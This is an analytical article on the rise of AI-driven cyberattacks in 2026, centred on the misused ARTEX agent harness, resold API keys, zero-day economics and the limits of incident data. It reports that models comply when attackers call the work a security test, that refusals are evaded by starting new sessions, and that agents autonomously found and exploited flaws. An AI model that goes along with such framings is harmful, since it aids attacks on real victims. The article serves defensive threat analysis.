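Many of them use ARTEX, a free harness that a developer called Autumn-27 released in July for authorized security tests. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX has AI agents look for a way in, exploit it and copy out data. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August. In some attacks, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX against financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

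The developer took ARTEX offline on October 8, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC names five similar tools, so removing every copy of ARTEX would probably have achieved little.

ARTEX works with models from many companies. Investigators found DeepSeek's Flash models most often on the attackers' installations they examined. These models are much cheaper and weaker than GLM-5.3, and they comply without visible objection when the user calls the work a security test. Their prevalence is a reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 caused the rise that the NCSC describes, even though its weights came out just before the rise. A free harness that anyone could run seems to have mattered more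 than an advance in model skill.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike similarly says the safeguards of older models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who meets a refusal can often just start a new session. The article also reports that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

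### Did AI find the flaws they used?

In at least one attack, an AI agent found the flaw it exploited. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how to search. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through an input such as a search box. Johnson doesn't say whether the flaw was in the organization's own code or in a product with other users, so it may or may not have been a zero-day in widely used software.

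The FBI's list of entry methods includes many flaws of this type. ARTEX has exploited SQL injection, web services that require no login, and pages that show one user another user's records. It has also used administrator passwords left in a web page's code, weak passwords, leaked credentials and stolen settings for companies' private networks. The NCSC likewise found that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it saw were "new or novel".

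A flaw in one company's own website usually gets no CVE entry, because the CVE catalog covers products that other people use. Attackers could therefore break into thousands of such websites without changing Google's count of zero-days or CISA's list of exploited flaws.

These are also the cheapest flaws for defenders to find. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash found flaws in a web application for 10 cents each when given the source code. The attacker in Argentina apparently had to probe a running system from outside, which is harder. Price is no longer much of an obstacle to defending this kind of software, but someone in the organization still has to run the search and fix the flaws it finds.

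### Resold access

The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to free harnesses combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". An API lets other programs use a model, and customers identify themselves to it with a secret key. Criminals buy stolen keys from one another, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The buyer can use a closed model without their own account, and the key's owner is billed for it.

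Resale of stolen keys weakens any restriction that depends on knowing who the customer is. If the AI company blocks a stolen key, the buyer loses only that key. Safeguards inside the model still apply, so a stolen key for Claude Fable 5.2 would not give the buyer the abilities of Mythos. A lower list price matters more to a maintainer who pays for every token than to someone using a stolen key, although resellers may lower their prices too.

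Open-weight models make some of this trade unnecessary. Axios reported in June that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. The security consultant Jason Baker said then that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks weren't very good, and he thought few criminals yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale. ARTEX, released in July, supplied much of that skill.

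### Why would an attacker bother with a zero-day?

Attackers can substitute one way in for another, so a fall in the price of zero-days need not lead to a proportional rise in their use. A zero-day has a high initial cost, which the attacker can spread over all the victims. With stolen passwords, the attacker has to find new ones for each victim. Let F be the cost of finding a zero-day and building a reliable exploit, v the further cost of using it on each victim, r the cost per victim of getting in with passwords, and m the number of victims. The zero-day is the cheaper choice only if

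F < m × (r − v)

Suppose v is $50. The table gives the most that a zero-day could then cost and still be worth buying.

| Number of victims | Passwords cost $300 per victim | Passwords cost $100 per victim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 200 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

If breaking in with passwords costs $300 per victim and AI cuts the price of a zero-day from $150,000 to $20,000, a criminal with 200 targets would save money by switching to the zero-day. Passwords would still be cheaper for 20 targets, and the zero-day was already cheaper for 2,000. But AI also makes passwords cheaper to find and test. If their cost fell to $100 per victim at the same time, the criminal with 200 targets would have no financial reason to switch.

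ARTEX fits the second column. Its agents test large numbers of login details and permissions with little human effort. In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd describes the attackers as "logging in, not breaking in", often by using trust that an organization has already granted. In one technique on the FBI's list, the attackers used a supplier's credentials to enter its business partners' systems, which an audit of the partners' source code would not have stopped.

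The calculation leaves out stealth and reliability, for which an intelligence agency may pay extra. A zero-day also loses its value once someone notices it, which tends to happen sooner when there are more victims. Even so, government-linked hackers often use flaws for which a patch was already available, according to the NCSC's annual report.

Attackers may later turn to zero-days if easier methods stop working. If companies replace passwords with safer logins and install updates within days, r goes up, and a zero-day becomes worth buying even to attack fewer victims. A rise in zero-day attacks could then partly reflect improvements in other defenses.

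### What do the incident data leave out?

Google could count only the zero-days that somebody caught. Its count misses skilled attackers who leave no trace, and it rises when detection improves, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Prevented attacks can't be counted either. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, but nobody knows how many of them attackers would have found and used.

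Reports can also rise because people look harder for break-ins. After weeks of news about data breaches, a Japanese company may check its records and find a break-in from the summer, which would count as an October report.

Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. The FBI suggests looking for rapid bursts of traffic, quick changes after a failed request, and the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself. Attackers can change such labels, so investigators will more often recognize AI use by careless attackers. These attacks are noisy for now, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. The number of recorded attacks could then level off while the actual number keeps growing.

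AI companies have a better view of how attackers use AI, but only among their own customers. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that misused its models. About 67% used AI to write malicious software, and 6.5% used it to move around inside networks they had already entered. More sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's models because the company monitors how they are used.

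Even official figures can confuse attempted break-ins with successful ones. The FBI wrote on November 13 that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a maker of backup software, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organizations' systems. *FBI warning* (2026), the version that JC Post published six days later, describes the result as "attempted sign-ins" to those systems.

Outages are also easy to mistake for attacks. Stanton found no evidence that ARTEX was involved in a series of failures at Microsoft, US banks and federal agencies in November. Johnson writes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the outages. If so, defensive work caused those outages, and a count of attacks would not include them.

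### Which trends would count for each side?

Both optimists and pessimists expected attacks to rise at first, so the rise this fall doesn't show which side is right. What happens after this first wave will be better evidence. Chauvin predicted a rough 2026 and 2027 before defenders benefit. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that AI would help attackers more, at least in the short term, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. In its annual report, the agency nevertheless expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their systems and can change them.

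| Measure | Would favor defenders | Would favor attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days used against heavily audited software, such as browsers | Fewer each year, though detection gets no worse | More, especially in code that defenders have already searched |
| Victims of N-days | Fewer, as fixes arrive sooner | More, as exploits appear sooner |
| Share of attempted attacks that succeed | Falls faster than attempts grow | Holds steady while attempts multiply |
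| Break-ins at small organizations | Return to the level of early 2026 | Stay at the level of this fall or go on rising |

The third measure would be the most useful, but companies rarely publish how many attacks they blocked. The FBI does record cases in which attackers got into a company's network but security software stopped ARTEX from spreading to the machines that control user accounts.

The share of newly exploited flaws that attackers use by the day the CVE entry appears can fall even if they use just as many zero-days as before. Suppose attackers use 100 newly exploited flaws in a year, 29 of them by that day. If the 29 stays the same the next year but the other 71 double to 142, the early share drops from 29% to 17% only because attackers are using twice as many known flaws.

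The gap between critical and exploited flaws can mislead in the same way, because more discovery by defenders can make attackers look less active even while they use far more flaws. CVE entries had risen by 125% by late October. If critical ones rose as much over the whole year, there would be about 9,000. CISA's additions to its list of exploited flaws could then grow by two thirds, from 240 to 400, and still fall from 6% to about 4% of the number of critical flaws.
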